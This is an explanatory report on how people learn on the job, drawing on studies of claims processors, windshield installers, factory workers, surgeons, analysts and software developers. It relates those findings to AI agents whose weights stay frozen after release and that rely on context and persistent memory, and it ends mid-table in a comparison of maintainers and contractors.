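# How human workers learn on the job and what that implies for AI learning

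## What learning on the job means for people and for AI systems

Learning on the job is lasting improvement at a job that comes from doing the work and from the people around it, not from earlier schooling or courses. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have studied it for more than a century, in telegraph offices, factories, hospitals and call centres. It has recently become a question for artificial intelligence too, because new employees keep improving for months or years, whereas the models behind today's AI systems normally stop changing once their developers release them.

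*Toward a theory of cultural transparency* (Wenger, 1990) describes how a large American insurer trained its claims processors. Etienne Wenger, then a doctoral student in computer science, joined the claims department as a trainee. On the first morning the recruits signed security forms and watched company videos. By the end of the first week they were processing a few medical claims together, and for the rest of the eight-week class they spent most of their time on live claims, with one to three lectures a week. For six weeks the instructors, experienced processors on leave from their usual work, chose claims that required only what the class had covered. A quality reviewer checked every trainee claim that led to a payment before the company paid it. After the class, the trainees moved to desks in their units. Their production quotas started very low and rose in steps, they did not have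 to answer the phone for quite a while, and they had up to a year to reach "level 5", the grade at which they stopped being trainees.

Over those months, the trainee most obviously gets faster at processing the same kind of claim, as the rising quotas require. The trainee also gets better at judging hard claims, deciding without an instructor at hand whether the plan covers a treatment. As that judgement improves, the company sends less of the trainee's work to quality review. The trainee also gets to know this particular employer's plans, codes, frequent memos and managers' habits, and learns whom to ask for help.

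Wenger thought the company had neglected the last of these. Most processors told him newcomers struggled on the floor because the class was too short, but he suspected it might even be too long. Trainees left behind most of the classmates they had learned to turn to, and their new neighbours had their own quotas and got no credit for helping. Many newcomers quit within weeks, and Wenger attributed much of this to the missing network. His later summary, *Communities of practice* (1991), concludes that processors' ability to do the job depends much more on their colleagues than on the company's official procedures. This is a participant's judgement about one office, and Wenger did not measure output or test how far a processor could get with the manuals alone. However, the general pattern of entry into the trade has lasted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners,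 and Investigators*, still describes beginners who take small claims under an experienced worker and get larger, more complex ones as they learn.

### The terms

The claims trainee learns on the job by processing claims, so the hundredth chiropractic claim takes half as long as the first. The two-hour lecture on chiropractic care does not count as learning on the job. The distinction is not always clear, since Wenger's class was officially a course but consisted mostly of real work.

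*Proficiency* is the level of performance an employer expects from an established worker in the role. At the insurer Wenger studied, the standard was level 5; another firm might choose a number of claims per day or a maximum error rate. A statement like "proficient after six months" means little unless the reader knows which standard the researcher used. A *learning curve* describes how performance changes with accumulated experience, for one worker or an organisation.

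A *general skill* is one that a worker can use at another employer. Familiarity with medical terms is an example. A processor told Wenger about recognising a jaw disorder from how a dentist described it. *Workplace-specific knowledge*, such as which colleague understands a particular client's plan, concerns one employer's people, systems, customers and habits, and it loses its value elsewhere.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people show in their work but cannot fully put into words. An experienced processor, for example, may sense that a claim looks wrong before finding the reason. The OECD's *Benefits, participation, drivers, and policy approaches* gives the "unwritten rules" of an organisation as another example. Those rules are specific to one workplace, but some tacit knowledge, such as the ability to spot a suspicious injury report, is useful in other workplaces too. Workplace-specific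 knowledge can also be easy to write down, as with a list of internal phone numbers.

*Feedback* is information about how well someone did something, whether it comes from results, customers, colleagues, managers or the worker's own checking. Wenger's processors got blunt feedback in the form of "voids", which upset them so much that they rarely forgot what they had got wrong. A *learning signal* is any information that a learner can use to improve, such as feedback, a memo about a changed rule or the sight of a neighbour handling an awkward claim. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A trainee who stops making a coding error after one void is more sample-efficient than one who needs ten.

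### How much of workplace learning is informal

Researchers usually divide learning at work into formal and informal. Formal training has a plan, a structure and a curriculum. Informal learning is everything else, and how much of it there is depends heavily on what one counts.

*The importance of informal learning at work*, a review by the labour economist Andries de Grip (IZA World of Labor, 2015, revised 2024), defines informal learning as acquiring skills by doing the work, watching others, taking instructions, receiving feedback or studying on one's own. By this definition, Dutch workers spent 22% of their working time in 2020 on activities from which they learned, down from 31% in 2004. Informal learning made up 91% of all the time they spent learning for work, and courses made up the rest. A newer round of the same research programme, ROA's *Leren en Ontwikkelen in Nederland* (2024),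 puts the informal share at 92%.

These numbers come from asking people what percentage of their working time they spend on tasks from which they can learn, as de Grip (2021) explained in *From lifelong learning to lifelong development*, a farewell lecture at Maastricht University. De Grip conceded that the measure can be criticised as subjective. It also counts all the time spent on such tasks as learning time, whereas a course counts only for the hours in the classroom. Twenty-two per cent of a 36-hour week is about eight hours, and people are mostly producing something during those hours. De Grip's answer is that workers, when asked, rate an hour of informal learning as highly as an hour of a course. This gives the measure some support, but the ratings are also self-assessments.

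An older American survey used a stricter method and found a smaller, though still large, share of informal learning. In *Results from the 1995 Survey of Employer-Provided Training*, Frazis, Gittleman and colleagues (1998) had employees of private establishments with at least 50 staff keep a log for ten days. The employees recorded each activity in which someone or something taught them a skill or gave them new information for the job, and the researchers sorted the entries into formal training, informal training and self-learning. Employees averaged 44.5 hours of training over six months, of which 31.1 hours (70%) were informal. The estimate is rough because fewer than half of the sampled employees returned a usable log. It amounts to a little over an hour of informal training a week, compared with eight hours in the Dutch survey. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions.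 The time a processor spends getting faster by working through a pile of claims would count as learning under the Dutch question but would not be recorded in the American log.

International survey results vary just as widely. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, 44% of American workers reported learning by doing every day, against 26% in Germany and 12% in South Korea. De Grip thinks the German figure may partly reflect apprenticeships, which teach people much of their trade before they take an ordinary job. In the EU's Adult Education Survey, participation in informal learning ranges from 29% to 93% across countries, according to the OECD's *Overview and key findings*. But that survey counts any deliberate attempt to learn something in the past year, including guided tours of museums. The OECD also points out, in *Enhancing the measurement of informal learning*, that people can report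 only the learning they notice. Wenger met this problem when telling a unit meeting how much learning went on in the office. The processors were surprised; they had thought of it as coping with change, and agreed only after hearing examples.

None of this shows how much informal learning improves job performance. De Grip lists as a weakness of the field that the causal effects on performance "are still unclear". People who learn a lot at work tend to be younger, more educated and in jobs with more novelty, and any of these could explain a difference in results. *Returns to different forms of job related training* (Fialho, Quintini and Vandeweyer, 2019) found that workers who learn informally earn 3.5% more. *Quantitative analysis of informal learning*, an OECD study using newer data, estimated a difference of about plus 2.5% by one method and minus 0.5% by another, and neither was distinguishable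 from zero. Wages are also a poor measure of skill, since an employer need not pay for knowledge that has no value to other employers. Weekly records of what individual workers produce are better evidence than hours or pay.

### What changes in a language model, and what does not

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers determined by training. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. At each point the model predicts the next fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Much of the model's knowledge of grammar, medicine and insurance law comes from this stage.

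Later stages of training include *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A checking program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This looks more like practice than anything else in a model's history, and it normally happens before release. After release, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

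Suppose an insurer sets an AI agent to work on claims. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take a series of actions, such as opening files and filling in forms. On Monday morning a supervisor types that this insurer wants a doctor's referral after the twelfth chiropractic visit. The sentence is now in the *context window*, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time, and it affects how the agent handles every later claim that day. The agent needed only one sentence, which is impressive sample efficiency, but the model's weights did not change during the day. If Tuesday's session starts with an empty context window, the agent will again fail to ask for a referral at the thirteenth visit.

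The usual remedy is *persistent memory*, which consists of notes, files and saved procedures that the surrounding program keeps outside the model's weights and supplies in later sessions. The supervisor's correction on Monday carries over to Tuesday only if a person, the agent or the program chose to save the rule, the program retrieves it when a chiropractic claim turns up, and the model applies it. Anything not saved is lost, including any feel for the work that built up over a day of similar claims. Some information can be lost even within a session, because a long job may outgrow the context window and force the program to drop or summarise older text. The developer may separately decide to keep records of the sessions and train a later model on them.

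*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on sequences of professional assignments, expresses both routes to improvement in one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is everything the agent retains outside them, and e is the experience available at step n, including any feedback. U is the procedure that turns the old state and the experience into a new state. When the weights are frozen, the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so only s changes. All the systems in the test ran with frozen weights.

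*Continual learning* is lasting improvement of an AI system during use, through its weights, its persistent memory or both, without loss of earlier abilities. The definition includes the last condition because training on new material can overwrite old skills. Researchers demonstrated this in neural networks in 1989, and it remains one reason developers do not let the weights change with every conversation. An agent that keeps a file of past claims has continuity, but it has learned in this sense only if the file helps it handle later claims better.

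AI researchers care about how people learn on the job because they disagree about what keeps capable models from doing whole jobs. Some, including the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, think the main obstacle is that models can't learn at work. On this view, a model may handle a single insurance claim better than most trainees and still be no more useful to the office in its sixth month than in its first week. Others think the gap is minor, or that longer context windows, better notes or new ways of updating the weights will close it. Part of the dispute is over how much of what a claims trainee learns can be written down. A well-kept file could hold the referral rule, the plan codes and the name of the colleague to ask, but it is much less clear that it could hold what an experienced worker notices in a claim that looks wrong.

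## How fast workers improve and how long proficiency takes

At the insurer Wenger studied, a claims trainee had up to a year to reach level 5. The company chose that limit, so it is weak evidence of how fast trainees improved. To track learning, researchers must repeatedly measure the same people doing the same work. Jovanovic (1995) dates the formal study of such records to 1899, when the psychologists Bryan and Harter reported on people learning to send and receive Morse code. After ten months the operators were four or five times as productive.

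### The shape of one person's learning curve

Practice makes people much faster at first and only slightly faster later on. Two formulas describe this pattern, and psychologists have argued for decades about which is right. In both, T(N) is the average time a person needs for a task on the Nth attempt:

Power law: T(N) = a + b·N^(−r)

Exponential law: T(N) = a + b·e^(−rN)

Here a is the best time after long practice, b is the extra time needed at the start, and r is the speed of learning. Suppose a claims trainee needs 30 minutes for a claim at first and will eventually need 10, so b is 20 minutes. Under the exponential law with r = 0.1, the extra time halves about every seven claims, to 10 minutes after seven claims, 5 after fourteen and 2.5 after twenty-one. Under the power law with r = 0.5, it is 10 minutes at the fourth claim, 5 at the sixteenth and 2.5 at the sixty-fourth. Each claim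 removes the same fraction of the remaining extra time under the exponential law, while under the power law that fraction is about r/N after N claims and so shrinks with practice.

The formula used for the learning curve affects how an employer can define proficiency. If the curve is exponential, a worker almost stops improving after a certain amount of practice, and the employer could estimate when that will happen. Under a power law, the worker keeps making small gains for a very long time, so the date of proficiency depends heavily on how close to the best possible performance the employer sets the threshold.

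In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom compared the power law and the exponential on 15 sets of experimental data, from motor skills to problem solving, using averages over all the participants in each experiment. The power law fitted better every time. Their 1982 paper, *Learning by Chunking*, described a computer model that sped up with practice by storing familiar patterns as single units. However, when Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted the two formulas to each person separately in 2000, using 17 data sets, the exponential did better in most cases.

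Averaging can produce a power law that no individual follows. For example, two trainees might both start out taking 20 minutes longer per claim than they eventually will. One removes half of the remaining extra time each week, and the other removes a tenth. In the first week, their average extra time falls from 20 minutes to 14, a drop of 30%. By the sixth week, the fast trainee has almost nothing left to gain, so the average mainly reflects the slow one and drops by only 12%. Learning seems to be slowing down, although each trainee is still removing the same fraction of their remaining extra time each week.

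The article *Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves that this can happen exactly. Let each learner's chance of making an error after practice time t be e^(−rt), and let the learning rate r vary between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. If that distribution has density g(r), shape k and scale s, the average error for the whole group is

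∫ e^(−rt) g(r) dr = (1 + st)^(−k)

which is a power law. With k and s both equal to 1, the group's average error after nine units of practice is 10%. A single learner with the group's average rate would by then be making an error about once in 8,000 attempts. The gamma distribution is the only one that gives exactly this curve, but uniform and half-normal distributions of learning rates soon come very close to a power law too. In simulations, a handful of learners was enough to make the power law fit better than the exponential. The same thing can happen within one person, if an analyst averages over tasks that the person learns at different speeds.

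Neither formula allows for a slow start. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, added a parameter τ for an initial delay:

T(N) = a + b(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

When τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential. When τ is large, the learner makes little progress at first, then speeds up, then levels off, as might happen when someone uses a slow method before discovering a quicker one. This delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of the tasks examined. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks, and found that a chain of separate power laws fitted better than a single one. Performance often dipped briefly at the transition from one power law to the next, then rose above its earlier level.

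All of this evidence concerns short tasks that people repeat hundreds of times, while most jobs combine many tasks that people learn at different rates. Even if a claims processor's improvement on each task followed an exponential curve, their overall improvement might not. The laboratory work still gives good reason to distrust a smooth curve fitted to a workforce's average output, particularly when the workforce is changing.

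### What new workers produce, month by month

The best-known study of individual output on the job covers installers at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. Most installers drove alone to the customer's car, and a computer system recorded how many windshields each one fitted. In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2007) used monthly records from January 1994 to July 1995 to follow 1,225 installers from their first month at the company. They compared each installer's later output with their own earlier output and concluded that it was 53% higher after a year.

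The 53% figure is approximate. It averages gains of 62% for installers on hourly pay and 37% for those paid per windshield (piece rates). Another estimate in the same paper puts first-month output 42% below the level a year later for people hired on hourly pay, and 36% below for people hired on piece rates. A worker who starts 42% below a level has to produce about 72% more to reach it. The coefficient behind the 62% gain also seems to be a shortfall of this kind, in which case the true rise was larger. The published article, *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008), keeps the 53% figure but gives the period as eight months instead of a year. One can safely conclude from the two versions only that output rose by about half or somewhat more.

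Installers hired on hourly pay did most of their learning in their first four months. Monthly estimates imply that their output was 42% below its later level in the first month, 24% below in the second, 15% in the third and 9% in the fourth. After that, the estimates vary within about 6% of the later level.

Some of the improvement may not have been learning. Shaw and Lazear point out that new installers could also have been trying harder, perhaps because they saw how much more those who stayed were earning. Effort certainly mattered at Safelite, because experienced hourly workers who were already fully skilled increased their output by 18% on average when they moved to piece rates.

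Turnover can also make workers seem to improve faster than they do. Installers who left within six months had started well behind. In the first month, those on hourly pay produced 37% less than those who stayed, though their pay was only 6% lower. When such workers leave, the average output of those who remain rises even if nobody has learned anything. Comparing installers with different lengths of service gave a learning curve more than 50% steeper in the early months than following individuals did. Following individuals removes this error, but it still measures people only while they remain in the job. The leavers had also been improving more slowly, and nobody knows how good they would have become.

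*Productivity Changes without Formal Training* (Weiss, 1994) studied about 2,000 newly hired production workers at three plants of a large telecommunications manufacturer. Plant A made components, plant B small final products and plant C large computers. The workers had no formal training programme and worked at benches, where they could set their own pace. Weiss calculated each worker's month-to-month change in output and took the median.

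| Months compared | Plant A, hired 1977 | Plant A, hired 1979 | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10.8% | 18.5% | 45.2% | 35.4% |
| 2 to 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 to 6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

By the sixth month the typical worker had stopped improving. For the workers hired at plant A in 1977, the median change from the sixth month to the end of the records was minus 1%. The large first jump overstates the improvement, because almost everyone spent some of the first month watching others. Still, the pattern is fairly similar to Safelite's, with most of the improvement in the first few months.

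The differences between the plants are harder to explain as learning. Plant B had the simplest jobs but the steepest gains. It also had a reputation for driving people hard, and 22% of its new workers quit within six months, compared with 9% at plant A and 12% at plant C. Pressure may have raised the pace of those who stayed and driven out people who did not expect to keep up. Weiss suspected that improvement may have levelled off partly because colleagues discouraged anyone from working much faster than the standard. If so, workers settled at a pace the group accepted and may have been capable of more.

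The slowest starters at plant A were still improving in their sixth month, when the average output of the bottom quarter was 5% higher than in the fifth. *The Economic Pay-Offs to Informal Training*, a study of 2,803 American telephone operators over five months of 2001, also found that operators with lower initial proficiency improved more after informal training. At Safelite, by contrast, the weak starters who left had been improving slowly. Probably some slow starters catch up and others leave, so that a firm's records after a year contain mainly those who caught up.

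In very simple work, workers can improve within days. *Incentivizing Learning-By-Doing* (Graff Zivin, Kahn and Neidell, 2019) used the barcode records of roughly 1,300 pickers on a farm in California's Central Valley in 2009 and 2010. Everyone earned at least $8 an hour. Grape pickers who filled 32 boxes in a day got about 30 cents for each further box. Blueberry pickers who filled 25 buckets got a $12 bonus, plus 50 cents for each further bucket.

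Blueberry pickers had an 18% chance of reaching their target on their first day, and this rose by 15 percentage points over ten days. For grape pickers, the chance rose by only 4 points, from 49%. Blueberry pickers improved even when they were far below the target, so they were not just learning to stop at the bucket that earned the bonus. They averaged 20 buckets a day, and daily output grew by 4 to 8 buckets across most of the range from slow to fast pickers. Grape pickers averaged 33 boxes a day and gained one or two.

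Graff Zivin and colleagues limited the main analysis to people who completed at least ten days so that departures wouldn't distort the curve, but the results barely changed when they included everyone. Every blueberry picker had the bonus and no grape picker did, so the study could not separate the effect of the pay scheme from that of the crop. The researchers attribute the faster learning to the bonus, but blueberries may leave more room for improvement. Ripening fruit also accounts for part of the rise, since the crop tended to become more plentiful as pickers gained experience.

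### What a slow start costs

Suppose a new worker produces 100 units a week at first, a proficient worker produces 153, and the newcomer's output rises evenly from one level to the other over a year. Average output for the year is 126.5. The shortfall against a proficient worker is

(153 − 126.5) / 153 = 17%

or about nine weeks of a proficient worker's output over 52 weeks.

Output did not rise evenly in the jobs studied by Shaw and Lazear and by Weiss. If output climbs to 153 in eight months and then stays there, the shortfall for the year falls to 12%, or six weeks of output. If the climb takes four months, the shortfall is 6%, or three weeks. A worker who starts and ends at the same levels but closes half of the remaining gap every month loses only about two weeks over the year. The same calculation using the monthly estimates for Safelite's hourly hires gives a loss of about five weeks,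 mainly because those installers started further behind than the worker in the example.

So "53% higher after a year" can describe a new hire whose employer loses two weeks of output or nine weeks. The calculation also leaves out the time colleagues spend helping and the cost of hiring people who leave before they improve.

### How long different roles take

Comparisons between roles are much rougher than the Safelite records, because each researcher defined proficiency differently. Even "the output of an established worker" is a vague standard, since established workers differ a great deal. *The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages* (Bishop, 1994) cites evidence that the standard deviation of output among people in the same job was about 14% of average output for factory operatives, 28% for craft workers and 35% for sales clerks. A fully trained sales clerk could therefore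 permanently produce a third less than the average.

Outside the factory, the most widely quoted times come from a 2003 study by Mellon, a financial company. *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly*, by Rollag, Parise and Cross in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports them as average weeks to "full productivity" but doesn't say what level of output that means. People who moved within a company needed about half as long as outsiders, which suggests that outsiders spend much of their time getting to know the company. The numbers are plausible but deserve less weight than counts of finished work.

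Zhou and Mockus followed software developers on four projects and found that the number of tasks they completed per month levelled off within a few months on three small and medium projects, but took up to 12 months to level off on a large one. New developers at Microsoft often take several weeks to match the productivity of existing staff, according to *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017). The developers interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) thought they had needed two to six months to settle in. One graduate could finish work alone after four months but said, "I do not think I am already part of the team."

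| Role | Threshold | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueberry pickers | Share of days at the bonus target stops rising noticeably | About 10 days | Graff Zivin and colleagues |
| Production workers | A calendar month at 82.5% of an experienced worker's expected output | Almost all by month 3 or 4 | Weiss |
| Production workers | No further monthly gain for the typical worker | About 6 months | Weiss |
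| Windshield installers | Output 53% above its starting level | 8 months or a year, depending on the version | Shaw and Lazear |
| Claims processors | "Level 5", the end of trainee status | Up to a year | Wenger |
| Clerical staff | "Full productivity" | 8 weeks | Mellon, in MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Professional staff | "Full productivity" | 20 weeks | Mellon, in MIT Sloan Management Review |
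| Executives | "Full productivity" | More than 26 weeks | Mellon, in MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Microsoft developers | Productivity of existing employees | Often several weeks | Rastogi and colleagues |
| Developers, small and medium projects | Tasks per month level off | A few months | Zhou and Mockus |
| Developers, large project | Tasks per month level off | Up to 12 months | Zhou and Mockus |
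| Developers in agile teams | Their own sense of having settled in | 2 to 6 months | *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* |

Employers also track milestones that come much earlier. A common one in software is the first pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before accepting it. *EngThrive* (2026) describes an organisation of about 4,000 developers that gave new hires a deliberately trivial first change to make. This brought the first pull request forward by 30%. Over their first twelve months, these developers also made 23% more pull requests than a control group, which suggests that the trivial task did more than game the measure. In interviews, they said the first change was valuable because it involved setting up the tools and learning how the team worked. These results are a good argument for giving new hires an early, easy success,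 though the number of pull requests is a crude measure of output, since developers can split the same work into more of them.

AI tools have made these milestones harder to interpret. DX, a company that sells productivity measurement, analyzed six multinational firms in *AI cuts developer onboarding time in half*. New hires who used AI daily reached their tenth pull request in 49 days, compared with 91 days for those who did not use it. The daily users may have differed from the others in skill or in the work they got, and the AI may have written part of their code. Reaching the tenth pull request sooner is useful to the employer, but it does not show that the developer knows the system better.

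The output of teachers, air traffic controllers and surgeons is harder to count than windshields. A teacher's results depend on the pupils, and a surgeon's on how ill the patients were. In licensed work and the skilled trades, the usual threshold for proficiency is permission to work alone, which depends on examinations, required hours or an assessor's judgement. Workers reach it when an institution is willing to trust them, which may not be when they stopped improving. Much of their preparation also takes place before their first ordinary job.

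Official surveys cover a far wider range of occupations but have a similar limitation. The US Occupational Requirements Survey counts schooling, licences and earlier experience as preparation time, along with training after hiring. O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, also groups jobs by a mixture of education, experience and training. Most of a lawyer's long preparation on either measure is therefore not learning on the job in the sense used here. The UK Skills and Employment Survey comes closer, because it asks workers how long it took them, after starting their type of work, to learn to do it well. But workers judge for themselves what counts as "well", and they are recalling something that may have happened decades ago.

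### When a new employee starts to pay

The common claim among managers that a new employee is not net productive for six months mixes up several milestones. A new hire first breaks even on a weekly basis when the value of a week's work exceeds their pay plus the cost of the help they receive. They break even overall some time later, when the surplus has repaid the losses of the early weeks. They reach full output when they produce as much as an established worker, and mastery when they can handle the hardest work in the role.

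The first of these, covering weekly cost, happens no later than the day a newcomer reaches full output. It probably happens earlier, because an established worker worth employing produces more than they cost. Almost all of Weiss's production workers had reached 82.5% of standard output by their third or fourth month, and the typical worker had stopped improving by the sixth. On Mellon's figures, clerical and professional staff also reach full productivity before six months. The claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about weekly contribution. It could be true of executives and of developers on large projects, but the figures for them do not establish it.

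The claim is more plausible if it means that the employer has not yet recovered its early losses. Suppose an established worker produces $1,000 of value a week and costs $800. A newcomer on the same pay produces $650 a week at first and improves evenly to $1,000 over 17 weeks, while the cost of colleagues' help falls evenly from $200 a week to nothing over the same period. The employer loses $350 a week at first, breaks even for the week in week 11, and recovers its accumulated losses by week 24, or after about five and a half months. If the worker costs $600 a week, the employer reaches those points in weeks 5 and 10. At $900, it reaches them in weeks 14 and 47.

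These numbers are invented, but they show that payback depends at least as much on the employer's margin as on how fast the person learns. None of the output studies above measured payback directly. Shaw and Lazear did not know what a fitted windshield was worth to Safelite, so they could not calculate when an installer became profitable. They found that pay under the hourly scheme stayed flat for the first 19 months while output rose steeply, and inferred that the company was probably bearing the cost of the slow start. Safelite also had to bear the cost of installers who left within six months, some of whom may never have repaid any of it.

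Mastery takes longer, and it tends not to show up in counts of finished work. Zhou and Mockus found that developers' productivity levelled off after a few months when measured in tasks per month, but kept rising throughout the three years they measured when they adjusted for task difficulty. Over the same period, the developers steadily took on tasks that mattered more to customers, to the rest of the system and to the project's future.

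Social knowledge also takes longer than the usual settling-in period. *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined records of how more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022 communicated with colleagues. Their networks grew gradually, but after six months they were still significantly behind those of established employees. Remote work, which was common at the time, may explain some of the gap. Many of the new employees were probably doing their own tasks competently by six months, while knowing fewer of the colleagues who could help with an unfamiliar problem.

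## General skill and knowledge of one workplace

The gap between internal movers and outsiders in Mellon's figures suggests that part of what a newcomer learns is useful at only one employer. One way to estimate that share is to measure how much of a worker's improvement remains after they change employers.

For AI, whether a skill or piece of knowledge is general or specific to one workplace largely determines who has to teach it. A developer can train a general skill, such as reading medical terminology, into a model's weights once, and every copy of the model then has it. Claims offices have different habits, which change after the model's release, so each office must supply its own or the agent must pick them up there. This might still cost less than teaching people, because an insurer pays to teach its ways to every new trainee, whereas all the agents in an office could use a rule that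 one of them has saved.

### What managers estimate

Economists have mostly tried to measure workplace-specific skill through pay, with little success. *Returns to Tenure* (Theodoropoulos and Singleton, 2026) compares 47 studies of how wages rise with time at one employer, and the estimates for ten years range from about zero to almost 30%. Jobs that suit the worker tend to pay well and last, so long-serving staff can earn more without having learned anything specific to the firm. Some of what looks like knowledge of a firm is really knowledge of its industry. In a 1995 study by Neal, which the paper cites, workers who lost their jobs and found new ones in the same industry kept much of the wage return to their earlier tenure, while those who changed industry lost far more of it. A developer could train an AI agent in industry knowledge once for many customers, so estimates that count this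 knowledge as workplace-specific overstate what the agent would have to learn on site.

Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) avoid some of these problems by asking managers about productivity. For their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, they surveyed 2,747 Danish firms, about 18% of those they invited. Each manager imagined hiring someone aged 35 or over, with no relevant experience, into the firm's most common occupation. The manager then estimated how many years this person would need at the firm before more time there brought no substantial gain in productivity, and how many years hires with more experience would need to reach the same level.

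| Relevant experience before joining | All jobs | Jobs a beginner learns in 1 year | Jobs a beginner learns in 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1–2 years | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 5–9 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the jobs that take longest to learn, three or four years' experience elsewhere shortens learning at the new firm by about three years. Further experience saves less time. Across all jobs, a hire with ten years' experience still needs about eight months to learn the job, roughly a third of the time a beginner needs.

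Turning these answers into productivity takes another step, because anyone who stays put gains a year of tenure and a year of general experience at the same time. Caplin and colleagues separate them by comparing workers with equal total experience. Let P(E, T) be the productivity of someone with E years of relevant experience before joining and T years at the firm, and let M be the number of years a beginner needs to reach the maximum. The beginner's average yearly gain is

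[P(0, M) − P(0, 0)] / M = [P(0, M) − P(M, 0)] / M + [P(M, 0) − P(0, 0)] / M

The term with P(0, M) on the right-hand side gives the return to tenure by comparing a person who spent M years at this firm with one who spent them elsewhere. The remaining term gives the return to experience by comparing the experienced outsider with a beginner.

In jobs that take a year to learn, productivity grows by 12.0% over the year, with 10.8 points from tenure and 1.2 from experience. In jobs that take five years or more to learn, it grows by 7.6% a year, with 3.0 points from tenure and 4.6 from experience. These figures imply that workers who change employers would keep about 60% of their improvement in the jobs that take longer to learn, but only 10% in the one-year jobs. If a firm replaces a five-year employee in one of the longer-to-learn jobs with someone who has five years' experience elsewhere, the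 position's productivity immediately falls by 15%.

The estimates of how much productivity grows are less reliable than the estimates of how long the growth takes. Managers reported years and wages, and Caplin and colleagues inferred output by assuming that productivity rises at a steady rate and that expected pay equals expected output over the whole period of employment. They also had to assume that starting pay is 7% above starting productivity. This was the smallest figure that fitted the answers, and a larger one would imply faster growth. The estimated first-year gain of 12% looks low compared with the gain at Safelite, where installers' measured output rose by about half.

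The split between tenure and experience depends less on these assumptions. If growth is steady, a hire who needs 40% as long as a beginner also has about 40% of the improvement left to make, whatever the growth rate. For the quick jobs, though, the questionnaire was too coarse. It accepted only whole years, according to the online appendix by Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2026), so a manager who thought an experienced hire needed three months had to answer zero or one. The averages of 0.5 in the table mean that about half the managers chose each. As a result, the 10% for quick jobs could easily be far too low.

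### The same person in two workplaces

Some surgeons operate at several hospitals, so their results can be compared across workplaces without relying on anyone's estimate. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations performed by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. Most of the surgeons were contractors, while the nurses, technicians and other team members typically worked for one hospital. Huckman and Pisano measured performance by the share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for how ill they were beforehand.

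Because the same surgeon appears at different hospitals in the same period, the analysis can separate how well a surgeon does at a particular hospital from the surgeon's overall ability and the hospital's overall quality. Surgeons who operated more often at a hospital in a given year had better results there. Operating more often at other hospitals made no significant difference to those results.

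Huckman and Pisano consider two explanations. Surgeons may come to know a hospital's staff and equipment, or those who bring in many patients may have enough influence to get the best nurses and anaesthetists. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), offers preliminary evidence for the first explanation, according to its abstract as quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009). Surgeons might also take more patients to the hospital where they already do well, and the data cannot show whether a surgeon and a team learned to work together or suited each other from the start. The study is good evidence that part of a surgeon's performance is specific to one hospital, but it cannot show how large that part is, because the method deliberately removes the skill a surgeon carries everywhere.

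Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, studied star research analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Stars who changed employer got worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. This contradicts the common belief, described by Groysberg (2011), that an outstanding professional at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley and do just as well.

Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because people become stars after unusually good years and the next years tend to be more ordinary. But this doesn't easily explain why the results depended on the kind of move. The later version, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), found the largest declines among stars who moved to less capable firms and among those who moved alone. Stars who took colleagues along, or joined a more capable firm, showed no significant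 decline.

An analyst at a weaker firm has worse support, so a lasting decline in performance there may not be due to lost knowledge. Moves between equally capable firms are better evidence. Analysts who made those moves also did worse, but only for two years, about what one would expect if they were learning how a new firm works. However, the moves were not random. A strong firm may have hired people who were still improving, and it may have taken on a whole team only when it was confident in the star.

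### Maintainers and contractors

The comparison people most often cite in arguments about AI is much smaller. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures tasks by how long they take people. In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues took five real issues (bugs to fix or changes to make) from a repository of METR's own code and split one in two, making six tasks. The repository's maintainers did the work as part of their jobs, and skilled professional contractors from outside METR attempted some of the same tasks. Only four tasks have times for both groups.

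| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stopped on a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 16 |
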